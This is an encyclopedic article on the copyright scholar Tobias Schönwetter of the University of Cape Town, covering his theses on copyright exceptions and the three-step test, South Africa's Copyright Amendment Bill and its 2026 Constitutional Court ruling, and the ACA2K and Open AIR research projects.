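# Tobias Schönwetter: intellectual property scholar at the University of Cape Town

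## Education, posts and the Intellectual Property Unit

Tobias Schönwetter is a German-trained lawyer and an associate professor at the University of Cape Town (UCT) in South Africa, where he directs the law faculty's Intellectual Property Unit (the IP Unit). He writes about how copyright and related laws help and harm poorer countries. He first focused on education and research, and more recently on data and artificial intelligence. Most English-language sources spell his name Schonwetter, without the umlaut.

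### Copyright, exceptions and open licences

Intellectual property (IP) means legal rights over creations and inventions. The University of Cape Town's *Intellectual Property*, an introduction for people at the university, lists copyright, patents, registered designs and trade marks; lawyers usually count trade secrets as well. An inventor has to apply for a patent, which generally expires after twenty years. A trade mark protects the name or sign a business trades under, for as long as the business keeps renewing it. An author gets copyright by writing the text down, without having to apply, and it lasts for decades after the author's death. Copyright covers the particular words, pictures, music or code, but anyone can use the ideas and facts in them.

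Schönwetter's doctorate is about how developing countries should use the room that treaties leave them to set exceptions and limitations to copyright. These are rules in copyright statutes that let people use works in certain ways without the owner's permission. Without them, the owner of the copyright in a textbook could stop anyone from copying it, translating it or putting it online, and even a student photocopying a page or a reviewer quoting a line would need permission.

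An open licence is permission that the owner gives once, to everybody, on standard terms. The best-known are those of Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation that began in the United States. Its least restrictive standard licence requires little more than credit to the author. Others add conditions, such as "NC", which rules out commercial use, or "ND", which rules out sharing altered versions. Open licences cover only works whose owners choose to grant them, whereas a copyright exception applies even if the owner objects. Campaigners for access to knowledge, who aim to get learning materials and research to those who need them, tend to want both exceptions and open licences.

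### From Hamburg to Cape Town

Schönwetter took his first law degree at the University of Hamburg and practised law in Germany, according to his University of Cape Town staff page, *Associate Professor Tobias Schonwetter*. *Tobias Schonwetter*, his profile on the site of Open AIR, the African and Canadian research network he co-leads, adds study and practice in the United States. GISWatch's *Tobias Schonwetter*, an older author profile from a yearly report on digital policy, has almost the same sentence as the Open AIR profile, so the two probably come from one text. The UCT page, which mentions no American period, is the better guide.

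He then moved to UCT for a master's degree in law. His 2005 thesis dealt with what digitisation and the internet meant for "fair use" in South Africa. At about the same time, he began practical work on copyright in education. UCT's list of his publications includes a 2005 document on copyright in education for Commonwealth countries and a 2007 copyright guideline, both written for the Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental body for distance education.

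His doctorate followed in 2009, supervised by Julien Hofman, an associate professor in UCT's Department of Commercial Law. In his thesis, *Safeguarding a fair copyright balance*, Schönwetter (2009) asked whether the prevailing international understanding of copyright is fair to developing countries. He submitted it in February 2009 but had finished nearly all the research by the end of 2007, so it may not reflect later changes in the law. The thesis is not openly licensed, and the notice on its cover permits only private study and non-commercial research.

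Schönwetter writes in the preface that UCT gave him its Research Associateship Award three years in a row, and that he also received money from the Mellon Foundation, an American charity, and the foundation of Mark Shuttleworth, the South African software entrepreneur. He thanks many of the people then working on access to knowledge in South Africa, including Andrew Rens of the Shuttleworth Foundation and Denise Nicholson of the University of the Witwatersrand, who ran a newsletter on copyright law. He also thanks his colleagues at Chetty Law and on the African Copyright and Access to Knowledge project (ACA2K), a study of copyright in eight African countries, for the chance to apply his knowledge. He thanks Creative Commons and a related group, iCommons, most warmly, for introducing him to "the people that copyright law is really about", by which he means users and creators.

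Schönwetter was therefore already part of the movement when he took up the question. One of the foundations that supported his doctorate was also where Rens was based. The speaker biographies for *Right to Research in Africa, South Africa 2023* (2023) describe Rens as the founding legal lead of Creative Commons South Africa. This background helps explain why the thesis starts from fairness to developing countries, which a publisher's lawyer probably would not have done. It doesn't count against the legal analysis, which depends on the treaties and statutes.

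His later posts overlap, and the sources date only some of them. ACA2K began while he was still a doctoral student. *Dr. Tobias Schonwetter*, an earlier profile from Open AIR, lists him as a principal investigator and as lead researcher for South Africa from 2007 to 2011, when he became co-principal investigator of ACA2K's successor, Open AIR. He was also a postdoctoral fellow at UCT's Intellectual Property Research Unit, as the IP Unit was then called.

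In 2009 he became legal lead of Creative Commons South Africa. The date comes from *Tobias Schonwetter*, a biography on the website of CopyrightX, a copyright course based at Harvard Law School. A legal lead works to fit the licences to national law, and his UCT page lists among his publications guidelines from 2013 for South Africans who want to license their own work. He later coordinated Creative Commons' work across Africa. He also worked outside the university as a senior manager for technology and innovation law at PwC South Africa, part of the international accounting and consulting firm. He had left both jobs by January 2018, when CopyrightX last updated its biography.

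He was already director of the IP Unit by that date, but no biography gives the year he took over. The University of Ottawa's *Tobias Schonwetter* lists him as an assistant professor, whereas UCT, his employer, and the 2023 conference biographies list him as an associate professor. He teaches IP law and information technology law.

### The Intellectual Property Unit

UCT set up the unit in 2007, alongside a new chair in IP law. The chair's first holder, Julian Kinderlerer, had graduated from UCT in chemistry and left for Cambridge in the 1960s as a student activist whom the apartheid authorities increasingly disliked. He later moved from molecular biology into law through his work with a British advisory committee on genetic manipulation. According to UCT News' *Former activist back at UCT* (2007), he was to spend half of each year in Cape Town and half at Delft in the Netherlands. South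 Africa's Innovation Fund contributed R3 million to the five-year appointment. The Mellon Foundation, which also supported Schönwetter's doctorate, helped to pay for the research unit.

According to UCT News' *Innovation Fund underpins new chair*, the unit's first event was a symposium on IP teaching and research in January 2007, which the law faculty organised with the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for the field. The dean of law, Hugh Corder, argued there that multinational companies and developed nations had kept their dominance by controlling the rights in medicines, crop seeds, software and books. He wanted new proposals from independent research. The unit's position has stayed roughly the same. According to the University of Cape Town's description of its commercial law units, the IP Unit considers it critical that developing countries help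 to shape IP policy worldwide as well as at home. Its academic research therefore has a declared policy aim.

The unit's stated scope includes biotechnology, information technology, medicine and agriculture, along with patents, copyright and "access and benefit-sharing", the rules under which users of a country's plants or traditional knowledge share the gains with the people who supplied them. Kinderlerer's background probably explains much of that range. Schönwetter's own publications are mostly about copyright.

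The unit runs UCT's version of the CopyrightX course. It also had a link with the African Regional Intellectual Property Organisation (ARIPO), an intergovernmental body that registers IP rights for its member states. The programme of an Open AIR conference, *Roundtable ownership of publicly funded research outputs* (2013), lists Caroline Ncube as the unit's deputy director and as a lecturer on the master's degree in IP that WIPO and ARIPO offer.

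The unit also sent the Department of Trade and Industry comments on the Copyright Amendment Bill in 2015 and 2017. Schönwetter's publication list includes two joint submissions. One was on the same bill, with other academics, in 2015, and the other was on the government's plan for a national IP policy, with a wider group of experts and campaigners, in 2016. A 2015 guide covers how to bring the Marrakesh Treaty into South African law. The treaty makes it easier to produce and share books in formats that blind people can read. In 2023 the unit's senior research associates included the law professors Jeremy de Beer of Ottawa and Sean Flynn of American University in Washington.

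Ncube, who was deputy director in 2013, now holds a research chair in the same department, which outsiders can easily confuse with the IP Unit. Her chair is part of the South African Research Chairs Initiative, a national scheme that the government's science department and the National Research Foundation established. She won it in May 2018, according to the University of Cape Town's *Fourth SARChI Chair in the Law Faculty* (2018). It runs in five-year terms, the first from 2019 to 2023 and the second, upgraded to the scheme's first tier, from 2024 to 2028. The IP Unit is a standing part of the faculty and predates the chair's first term by twelve years.

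Their subjects also differ in emphasis. The chair ties its research to the goals of jobs, education and innovation in South Africa's National Development Plan. The University of Cape Town's *SARChI Intellectual Property, Innovation and Development Newsletter* (2025) reports that the chair's recent output includes studies of regional product names, plant varieties and food security, and the transfer of vaccine technology. Three postdoctoral fellows worked with Ncube that year. Their work still overlaps, though. The University of Cape Town's *Professor Caroline Ncube* lists her as an affiliate of the IP Unit, she and Schönwetter have published together, and Open AIR researchers took part in a symposium for young African IP scholars that her chair hosted in July 2025.

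### The iNtaka Centre and its LawTechLab

Schönwetter's second directorship dates from 2019. In October of that year, the dean of law, Danwood Chirwa, told guests at the faculty's 160th anniversary that UCT would create a centre for law and technology, the first in Africa according to the university. Davids (2019) reported in *UCT Law on the brink of a new frontier* that the faculty hoped to have a combined degree within five years that would bring computer science, mathematics and information systems students into the law programme. It also planned a postgraduate programme in law and technology and a skills course for law undergraduates.

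The centre is called iNtaka, the isiXhosa word for "bird". Two existing groups run it under Schönwetter's direction: the IP Unit and the Democratic Governance and Rights Unit, whose projects include AfricanLII, a free online source of African law. The original plan included a legal technology laboratory, now called the LawTechLab.

The University of Cape Town reports that in 2019 and 2020 the centre introduced an elective in cyberlaw for final-year students, prepared for a full master's programme and planned short professional courses. The centre also launched Citator, a tool that shows which cases a judgment refers to and which later decisions cite it. Lawyers need this information to judge whether a precedent still holds, and without such a tool they have to compile it by hand. The university does not list the combined degree, the most ambitious of Chirwa's plans, among the centre's activities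 for those two years.

Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave the iNtaka Centre a grant. Africa Legal's *Grant Ensures Growth of UCT iNtaka Centre* calls it substantial but gives no figure. As part of the grant, iNtaka was also to help build the African arm of the International Strategy Forum, a Schmidt Futures network for promising people in technology and policy, and to host a gathering of technologists, policymakers and innovators from across the continent. Schönwetter said at the time that the two organisations' aims were closely aligned.

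The centre has a postgraduate scholarship in law and technology named after the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation. According to Open AIR's *Thato Antonnete Muzola*, one holder is a Botswana-qualified attorney who works at iNtaka as a researcher while taking her master's degree, with a focus on AI regulation and corporate governance. In April 2026 the University of Cape Town still listed iNtaka (with its LawTechLab) and the IP Unit as separate research groups in its law faculty.

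### Advisory roles

In 2019 Schönwetter joined the Open Science Advisory Board of South Africa's Department of Science and Innovation. Open science means making research papers, data and methods available for others to read and reuse, so the appointment extended his interest in access from textbooks to publicly funded research. According to the University of Cape Town, he also regularly advises government bodies and non-governmental organisations, especially on copyright and open access.

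Schönwetter contributed to the 2010 IP Watchlist of Consumers International, a federation of consumer organisations, and was a principal contributor to the federation's 2013 proposals for updating the United Nations consumer protection guidelines for the digital age. South African journalists have interviewed him on subjects including students' access to books, spam and the sentence in a film piracy case.

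He has also been an associate member of the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society in Canada since 2018, according to UCT, or 2017, according to CopyrightX. The University of Ottawa also lists him as a former Global Law Professor at KU Leuven in Belgium and as a board member of UCT Press, which published two of the books he co-edited.

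## A fair balance in copyright: the theses and South African law reform

In his doctoral thesis, Schönwetter concludes that copyright law, as set out in the main treaties, is not fair to developing countries. He spends much of the thesis on what those countries can do about it while complying with the treaties, using South Africa as his example.

### One minimum for every country

Schönwetter defines a fair balance as one that gives creators enough incentive to produce new work and everyone else adequate access to it. Lawmakers also have to consider how copyright affects the rest of society. The right balance differs between countries and shifts with technology, but he thinks a country's level of development matters most. Strict protection benefits a country that exports more books, films and software than it imports, but a country that imports most of its textbooks sends royalties abroad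 and needs those books to be cheap because it has so many people to educate.

His second premise is that the treaties set the same minimum level of protection for all members. The main treaties are the Berne Convention of 1886, the 1994 TRIPS Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996. Members may give authors more protection than these require, but not less, and Schönwetter argues that the minimum is already higher than developing countries need. The treaties make some concessions to these countries, such as the 1971 appendix to the Berne Convention. He takes the concessions as proof that other governments accept his point, but they also weaken his complaint that the system ignores development.

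The third premise is that exceptions and limitations are the most important flexibility left to national lawmakers. Lawmakers can also keep the scope of copyright narrow and its term short, and allow parallel imports, which are genuine copies that a trader buys more cheaply abroad and brings in without the local rights holder's consent. But exceptions can directly address the needs of classrooms, libraries and blind readers.

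Schönwetter also takes a more radical position in the thesis, doubting both of the usual justifications for copyright. The first is that authors naturally own what they make, which he thinks rests on a romantic picture of the lone author. The second is that people need a reward to create. He objects that some of the greatest works are older than copyright and that people also write to teach or to make a name for themselves. He predicts that laws serving a minority against the interests of the majority will fail, and gives apartheid legislation as an example. The comparison is overdone, since he concedes on the same page that people would probably produce less without some protection.

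He therefore recommends that South Africa, Brazil, India, Russia and China form a standing committee and challenge the Western idea of copyright at WIPO and the WTO. He also wants them to press for shorter terms and a requirement to renew copyright, so that works nobody is exploiting enter the public domain sooner. In the meantime, he recommends that each country use the exceptions the treaties already allow.

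### The three-step test

The three-step test limits those exceptions. An exception must cover only certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The Berne Convention applies the test only to copying, but TRIPS and the WIPO treaty extended it to other rights.

The wording of the three-step test is vague, and the best guide to it is a WTO panel ruling from 2000 on a European complaint against two exceptions in American law. Schönwetter (2006) goes through the ruling in detail in *The 'Fair Use' Doctrine and the Implications of Digitising for the Doctrine*. An exception has to pass all three steps.

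1. *Certain special cases.* The law must define the exception clearly and keep it narrow. The panel did not ask whether its purpose was a good one, although a stated public purpose can help to show how far the exception reaches.
2. *Normal exploitation.* The permitted use must not compete with the ways owners normally earn money from the right in question and so cost them significant income. The panel counted markets that are likely to become important as well as existing ones.
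3. *Unreasonable prejudice.* Some harm to the owner is acceptable. It becomes unreasonable when the exception causes, or could cause, an unreasonable loss of income. Paying the owner can help, for example through a compulsory licence, under which the law allows the use in return for a fee.

The ruling binds only the parties to that dispute. In the thesis, Schönwetter uses it as a practical guide but objects that the panel reasoned mainly in economic terms, which may give too little weight to education and other public purposes.

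He also wants to change how the second step works. Digital technology lets publishers charge for private uses they could never have policed before, so a private copy can now conflict with a market that didn't exist when lawmakers allowed such copying. He would take private uses out of the second step and judge them only under the third, where a court can compare the owner's loss with the user's benefit. The result seems sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a text that applies all three steps to every exception. He says that an amendment would be cleaner, but that governments would struggle to agree on one.

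### One textbook under three models

The thesis sorts national laws into three models. Suppose a university library wants to scan a textbook and put it online for its students.

The European Union and Germany use specific provisions, a closed list of narrowly worded exceptions. The EU's 2001 Copyright Directive has 21, all but one of them optional for member states. One covers copying by libraries and educational establishments, one covers illustration for teaching, and another lets libraries show works from their collections on terminals on their premises. If its country had adopted them all, the library could probably show the scan on a reading-room computer, but none of them clearly lets it send the whole book to students at home. If a new technology falls outside the list, the library has to wait for the legislature to add an exception.

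The United Kingdom, Australia and South Africa use fair dealing, in which the statute lists permitted purposes and a court decides whether the use was fair. In 2006 the purposes in Australian law were research or study, criticism or review, news reporting and professional legal advice. A student who copies a chapter to study it has a good claim, but a library that copies the entire book for a class has a weaker one because the library itself isn't studying. Australian courts must also consider whether the work was available within a reasonable time at an ordinary commercial price, which counts against the library if the textbook is on sale. South African law had no rule on digitisation, as Schönwetter complained in 2006.

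The United States has fair use, which is open to any purpose. Its courts must consider at least four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use
- the nature of the work
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part is
- the effect on the work's market or value

The library's purpose is educational and it isn't selling anything, which helps its case. However, it has copied the whole book, and students who have the scan have little reason to buy a copy. It would probably lose a case over a textbook that is on sale and do better with one that is out of print, but it couldn't be certain of either until a judge ruled.

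Schönwetter's preference among these models changed over four years. In his master's thesis, *The implications of digitizing and the Internet for "fair use" in South Africa* (2005), he asked whether an international standard of fair use exists, worked through the three steps, and compared American, EU, German and British law. He put the thesis under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit and on the same terms.

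In the 2006 article, Schönwetter covers much of the same ground and takes a side. O. H. Dean, who wrote a handbook on South African copyright, had suggested using the four American fair use factors to interpret South Africa's own provisions. Schönwetter called this rash, because even American judges and scholars complain that nobody knows what fair use means. He thought a closed list equally unwise, because it adapts poorly to new technology. He preferred Australia's "middle way", as long as South Africa adjusted it to its own needs.

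By 2009 Schönwetter had come to accept a role for fair use. He recommends that developing countries include as many specific exceptions in their laws as possible, along with fair dealing provisions for purposes such as research and study. Fair use would be a fallback for cases that no other exception covers. He also recommends non-binding guidelines on fair use, which officials can update faster than a statute. His reason is that legislatures are slow. In many countries, for example, it was still illegal to copy a CD you had bought onto your own music player.

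He starts with the EU's 21 exceptions and adds others for distance learning, course packs, remixing, and works whose owners nobody can find after a reasonable search. For South Africa he adds translation for education, because the country then had eleven official languages. Combining a list with a fallback is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty he objects to in fair use, because a library would reach the fallback in the new and difficult cases where it most needed a clear answer.

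### Two doubts about the argument

Most of this depends on the claim that looser copyright helps poorer countries. One objection is that a country that pays authors badly will have fewer of its own. Schönwetter rejects such views as unfounded in theory and contrary to history. His main example is the United States, which gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891, while its own publishing industry grew.

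He gave more local evidence in 2006. By one estimate, only one to two million South Africans bought books regularly. Nelson Mandela's autobiography cost R135 in South Africa and about R70 from Amazon in the United States. He doubted that even large-scale copying by libraries would reduce sales much, because people who can't afford a book wouldn't have bought it anyway. This argument is convincing for those readers, but less so for a university with a book budget. It also barely covers local authors, who may have no larger market abroad to make up for lost sales at home.

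Later research gives him some support. Sean Flynn, later a senior research associate at the IP Unit, wrote on infojustice, a copyright policy website from the programme he directs, about a study of 21 countries over 45 years. More open copyright exceptions were associated with more scholarly output, and in a smaller group of countries the researchers found no associated harm to publishing or entertainment. These are correlations, and countries that loosen their copyright law may differ in other ways too.

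The other doubt is whether an open-ended exception can pass the three-step test. Several scholars Schönwetter cites think American fair use fails the first step, because "fairness" is too vague to define certain special cases. Martin Senftleben, who wrote a book on the test, disagrees. He argues that the test allows the common-law practice of defining exceptions through court decisions. The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 without having to change its fair use provision. Schönwetter left the question open in 2006. In the thesis he still saw a possible conflict, which is one reason he wanted fair use only as a fallback with guidelines. No WTO panel had ruled on fair use itself when he wrote.

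### Digital locks

A copyright exception is of little use if readers can't access the work. Publishers can put technological protection measures, or digital locks, on e-books, films and music to prevent copying. A lock can't distinguish a student quoting a paragraph from a pirate. Allowing everyone to copy a fixed share, such as 10 per cent, doesn't solve this, because what is fair depends on the purpose of the copying.

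Breaking the lock may then be illegal in itself. The WIPO Copyright Treaty requires its members to protect locks by law, and many countries ban bypassing them. Schönwetter counts three layers of protection: copyright in the work, the lock on the work, and the law against breaking the lock. If the library's textbook were a locked e-book, an exception could allow the library to copy a chapter, but the library could still be acting illegally if it broke the lock to do so.

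He recommends that developing countries protect digital locks no more than the treaty requires. He reads it as not requiring them to protect a lock that blocks a lawful use, and argues that, at the very least, a copyright exception should be a defence for someone who breaks a lock. He also warned against exaggerating the problem, since customers were complaining and companies were using fewer locks. That was a fair description of the music business at the time, but it has proved less accurate for e-books and streaming.

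### The Copyright Amendment Bill

South Africa's reform began with a different complaint, that well-known artists died poor while publishers and record labels kept most of the income. A government-appointed commission reported on musicians' rights in 2011. According to the Constitutional Court's *Ex parte President of the Republic of South Africa* (2026), the government published the Copyright Amendment Bill for comment in July 2015, and the Bill reached the National Assembly in May 2017. The IP Unit commented in both years.

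In November 2018 the parliamentary committee in charge described the bill as a hybrid. It would replace fair dealing with fair use, give examples of what is fair, and add specific exceptions for education, libraries and people with disabilities. This looks much like Schönwetter's 2009 proposal. But according to SAnews' *Trade, Industry Committee adopts copyright bills* (2018), the committee said it had based the model on Singapore's, so the likeness is not evidence that the committee drew on his thesis. The emphasis also differs, since he wanted fair use to apply only where no other exception did.

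Parliament passed the bill in March 2019, and publishers asked President Cyril Ramaphosa to send it back. Their consultant, André Myburgh, argued that the government had not properly assessed the bill's impact, that consultation had been inadequate, and that the bill took property without justification and broke treaties. According to infojustice, which favoured the bill, officials replied that they had done an assessment, though they never published it. Supporters added that Myburgh and other industry representatives had taken part in all the hearings. Parliament's legal adviser and an expert from UCT had found no merit in the constitutional and treaty objections. The infojustice article doesn't name the UCT expert, so the opinion can't be attributed to Schönwetter.

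The two sides also disagreed about a PwC report, cited by publishers, that predicted a 33 per cent fall in book sales. Flynn answered that its main source was a survey that averaged publishing executives' expectations. That is a serious weakness in a forecast, though it doesn't show that sales would not fall.

The bill would also have let users bypass digital locks for any purpose that an exception allows, much as Schönwetter had recommended. Myburgh called this a "blanket allowance to crack" the locks. Supporters replied that rights holders could otherwise use a lock to prevent any use that an exception allows.

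The sharpest dispute was over education. The bill allowed teachers and institutions to copy extracts, and in some cases whole textbooks, if no licence was available on reasonable terms, the book was out of print, nobody could find the owner, or the owner charged excessive prices. They could not copy for commercial gain. Publishers said these rules went further than American fair use and threatened their industry. Eve Gray, a former publishing executive doing research at UCT, replied that an imported textbook could cost a student R6,000, while book bursaries were regularly below R2,000. She found that 70 per cent of higher education students got most of their materials through informal digital sharing. Her figures are strong evidence that the market was failing students, but they don't show whether authors or the state should pay to fix this.

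Ramaphosa returned the bill to Parliament in June 2020 because he doubted its constitutionality. Parliament changed parts of it and sent it back in February 2024. Still not satisfied, he referred it to the Constitutional Court in October 2024. ReCreate, a coalition of South African creators, defended the bill there in a submission by Currie, Webber and colleagues (2025), *Copyright Reforms are Constitutional*.

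The Constitutional Court gave judgment on 26 June 2026. According to its *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026), the judges upheld fair use, finding that it was not too vague and that its limits on owners' property were justified. They also upheld the exceptions for quotation, personal use, computer programs and libraries. They declined to rule on the president's objection to the new royalty rights for creators, because he had not first raised it with Parliament.

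Eight of the nine judges struck down the main education exceptions as an arbitrary deprivation of property. In their view, the exceptions went further than the right to education required, shifted the state's duty to pay for textbooks onto copyright owners, and failed every part of the three-step test. Justice Majiedt dissented on this point. He thought the majority should have relied mainly on a separate Berne Convention rule for teaching, which permits uses that are fair and justified by their purpose. He also found enough safeguards in the bill and no evidence yet of how it would work in practice.

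The outcome is awkward for Schönwetter's thesis. He had argued that the three-step test favours specific exceptions over open-ended ones, but here the open-ended exception survived and specific ones did not. This is partly because an exception can specify who may copy and why, yet still allow too much copying. The court also has not shown that fair use satisfies the treaties. Its summary mentions the three-step test only in discussing education, and a WTO panel could view fair use differently.

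The majority did share his dislike of closed lists. *Constitutional Court Judgement on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa*, a 2026 summary sympathetic to the reform, reports that the majority preferred fair use to fair dealing because fair use can adapt as culture changes. If Parliament enacted only the provisions that survived, the university library could rely on the library exception or on fair use, which lists education among its purposes, but it would have no clear permission to copy a whole textbook for a class.

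The judgment did not bring the bill into force, as the music rights body SAMRO (2026) reminded its members. Parliament has to deal with the unconstitutional parts before the bill can go further. In a statement published by the International Publishers Association (2026), the Publishers Association of South Africa welcomed the finding against those parts. As of December 2026, the bill is still not law, more than eleven years after the first draft.

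In the meantime, a unanimous Constitutional Court has added a provision for people with visual and print disabilities to the existing Copyright Act, which applies until Parliament passes its own (Mhlantla, 2025, *Blind SA v President of the Republic of South Africa and Others*). But South Africa has still not joined the Marrakesh Treaty, so people with these disabilities can't borrow from the large digital libraries abroad. *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries* (Broughton, 2026) reported in October that the trade minister, Parks Tau, wanted the bill to become law before South Africa joined the treaty. Blind SA is suing him, arguing that the court has already made the existing Act compliant.

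## Research with Chris Armstrong, Jeremy de Beer and others

While he was finishing his doctorate, Schönwetter was also helping to run a study of how African students get hold of their books. He still works with several of the people involved. Nearly all the results appeared under joint names, so the credit is joint too. His main collaborators are:

- Chris Armstrong, a researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, who managed the research for the first project.
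- Jeremy de Beer, the Ottawa law professor, who holds a Canadian research chair in innovation and IP law.
- Caroline Ncube, his colleague at UCT, who has also served as an expert for WIPO and the African Union.
- Chidi Oguamanam, another Ottawa law professor, who specialises in Indigenous knowledge and access and benefit-sharing.
- Nagla Rizk, who founded and directs a centre on access to knowledge at the American University in Cairo's business school.

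### How students get their books

The African Copyright and Access to Knowledge project (ACA2K) began as a plan to survey copyright law, mainly in South Africa. Over nearly 18 months of planning it grew into a comparison of Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. More than 30 people took part, almost all of them African or based in Africa. The Shuttleworth Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds research in developing countries, paid for it. The main results are in *Access to knowledge in Africa* (2010), a book Schönwetter edited with Armstrong, de Beer, Dick Kawooya and Achal Prabhala.

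The researchers tested two hypotheses: that copyright in these countries did not maximise access to learning materials, and that changes could improve access. Both were likely to be confirmed, since hardly any country's copyright law puts access above everything else. The detail the project collected is more useful than its test of these hypotheses.

In each country, a team first studied the statutes and court decisions, using a checklist adapted from one that Prabhala and Schönwetter had written for the Commonwealth of Learning. The team then interviewed officials, people in education and rights holders about what copyright was supposed to do for access and what it did in practice. Finally, the principal investigators compared the eight countries. They concentrated on universities, partly because extreme poverty and missing infrastructure, which also keep people from books, usually matter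 less there.

All eight countries' laws met the minimum in the treaties, and many went beyond it. Ghana, Morocco, Mozambique and Senegal had extended copyright from 50 to 70 years after the author's death, although only Morocco had to, under a trade agreement with the United States. Egypt and Kenya had banned breaking digital locks, although they had not ratified the treaties that require a ban. But the countries made little use of the exceptions open to them. Only Uganda's law mentioned the needs of disabled readers, and no country's law dealt specifically with distance learning.

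In practice, students got their learning materials mainly by infringing copyright. They photocopied books or bought photocopies from shops near campus, because university textbooks often came from abroad and governments rarely subsidised them. In the law library of Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar, the shelves were full of photocopies because students had torn pages out of the originals. The library put up signs in which it asked students to copy pages instead of tearing them out, but warned that copying might be illegal.

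Some interviewees didn't see copyright as an obstacle. Most of them didn't know the law, and when the researchers explained it, they accepted that they were probably breaking it. At Makerere University in Kampala, students said that limits on library photocopying were harder on women, who tended not to stay late in the library because it wasn't safe. The researchers had hoped to learn more about such differences, but most interviewees had never thought about copyright and gender together, and the few answers were mostly anecdotes.

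The researchers also give two different explanations for the copying. In the companion article *Copyright and Education*, Schönwetter, de Beer and colleagues (2010) attribute it to people's inability, "not unwillingness", to comply. The matching passage in the book refers instead to people's determination to find the cheapest way to get a book. The difference matters for policy because, if the copyshop closes, students who were copying to save money may buy the book, but those who can't afford it will go without. The interviews don't show how many students belong to each group.

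Infringement was least widespread in South Africa, which also had the strongest copyright administration. The researchers do not treat one as the cause of the other, and they point out that countries with strong copyright administration probably also have better publishers and distributors.

### The South African study

In *South Africa*, the book's chapter on their own country, Schönwetter, Ncube and Pria Chetty show in more detail how an unclear law affects a university. The regulations let teachers copy only a "reasonable portion" of a work for a class, with one copy per pupil per course. They don't define that term, and no court had done so, because disputes over learning materials hardly ever reached a judgment.

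UCT paid for a blanket licence from DALRO, the society that collects fees for copying written works. The fee took account of the copying that fair dealing already allowed for free, but because the law was unclear, nobody could tell whether DALRO had reduced the fee enough. As one UCT interviewee explained, the licence was a poor deal if the law permitted generous copying, perhaps even of whole course packs, but the price was fairer if the three-step test kept free copying to a minimum, as publishers believed.

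The publishers' representative was fairly satisfied with the Copyright Act but thought the regulations were too vague and the courts poorly prepared. He said the government paid for most school textbooks, so their price kept few people from reading them, but he accepted that imported university books were a problem. The authors' representative wanted writers to be paid even when their work was free to read, and suggested the state could pay them. The Constitutional Court's majority later took a similar view of who should pay for textbooks, in its ruling on the Copyright Amendment Bill.

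Copyright enforcement was weak. In 2001 a group of publishers pooled their money to gather evidence against a photocopying shop in Empangeni, in KwaZulu-Natal. The court convicted the infringer and imposed three years in prison or a fine of R30,000, of which only half was payable. Two years later, police raided two shipping containers that housed a large copying business near colleges in the Western Cape. They seized the copies and the equipment, but nobody brought a case.

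Schönwetter, Ncube and Chetty conclude that people at UCT were probably copying much less than the law allowed, because they were unsure of the rules. They also think that most South Africans did whatever they believed to be legal, whether or not they were right. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on interviews with senior people in government, publishing and the university. The chapter includes no interviews with students and no count of copies. The team tried several times to interview someone from the Department of Education but could not. They acknowledge that UCT, a well-resourced university, is not typical of South Africa.

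The paper's recommendations on exceptions and digital locks largely match those in Schönwetter's thesis. It also recommends that UCT write a policy in simple terms telling students and staff what they could copy beyond the licence, since the university had none. That would have been much quicker than changing the Act, although UCT would still have had to decide for itself what a reasonable portion was.

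### From access to innovation

The idea for Open AIR dates from 2009, and the network launched in 2011 with researchers from the copyright project at its core. De Beer, Armstrong, Oguamanam and Schönwetter edited its first big book, *Innovation & Intellectual Property* (2014). IDRC again provided money, this time with Germany's development ministry.

The earlier ACA2K project was about who could use existing books. Open AIR covered patents, trade marks and traditional knowledge as well as copyright, because it was about how people in Africa develop new products and ideas, and whether IP rights help them.

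The 2010 South African chapter had already touched on the new question. A 2008 Act required universities to check publicly funded research for IP worth protecting before publishing it. Schönwetter, Ncube and Chetty objected that these checks could delay publication, and that the Act did nothing to put the results in the public domain. For the 2014 book, Ncube, Lucienne Abrahams and Titilayo Akinsanmi examined the effects of the rules at two universities.

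Schönwetter and de Beer led the new network as co-principal investigators, and the IP Unit in Cape Town administered it. The other four hubs were in Cairo, Lagos, Nairobi and Ottawa. Johannesburg has since become the sixth, and the Ottawa hub now handles most of the management. Open AIR counts about 150 experts across the hubs. Its group for new researchers, from master's students to postdoctoral fellows, has 185 members and alumni, compared with nine fellows at the time of the 2014 book.

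The network gets most of its core budget from the Canadian government, although it wants African countries to shape IP policy for themselves. Its largest completed grant was CAD 2.5 million from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, for 2015 to 2024. This reliance on foreign funding doesn't make the network's findings wrong.

### Collaborative IP

The editors' closing chapter in the 2014 book is about "collaborative intellectual property", which broadly means using IP rights to help people work together and share the gains. Owners more often use these rights to keep others out. The term can also mean leaving some rights unused so that knowledge can circulate.

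Some chapters of the book are about ways for a group to hold rights together. Adebambo Adewopo, Helen Chuma-Okoro and Adejoke Oyewunmi consider communal trade marks for Nigerian leather and textiles. Such a mark lets many small workshops sell under one name, though each then depends on the others to keep up the quality. Oguamanam and Teshager Dagne discuss geographical indications for Ethiopian coffee and Ghanaian cocoa. These reserve a place name for goods that come from that place.

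Gino Cocchiaro, Johan Lorenzen, Bernard Maister and Britta Rutert take up a harder case, the shared knowledge of the Kukula traditional healers in South Africa. Healers who keep their remedies secret can't easily learn from one another, but if they publish them, a company can use them without paying. The four authors consider a legal trust, in which trustees look after property on behalf of a group of beneficiaries. The trustees could let every healer in the group use the common knowledge and negotiate with any company that wanted to develop a remedy, so that it couldn't make a cheap deal with one healer. They would still have to decide who belonged to the group and how to divide the money, and they would have little power over outsiders who already knew the same remedy.

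The book draws on case studies in nine countries, based on interviews, group discussions and surveys. Such studies are good for showing why people share knowledge, what they worry about and where a legal rule hinders them. They can't show how common collaboration is across a country, or whether people would have invented more under stronger or weaker rights, since that would require comparing similar groups under different rules. Several chapters, including those on the trust and the communal marks, also weigh legal options, which doesn't measure how well an arrangement has worked.

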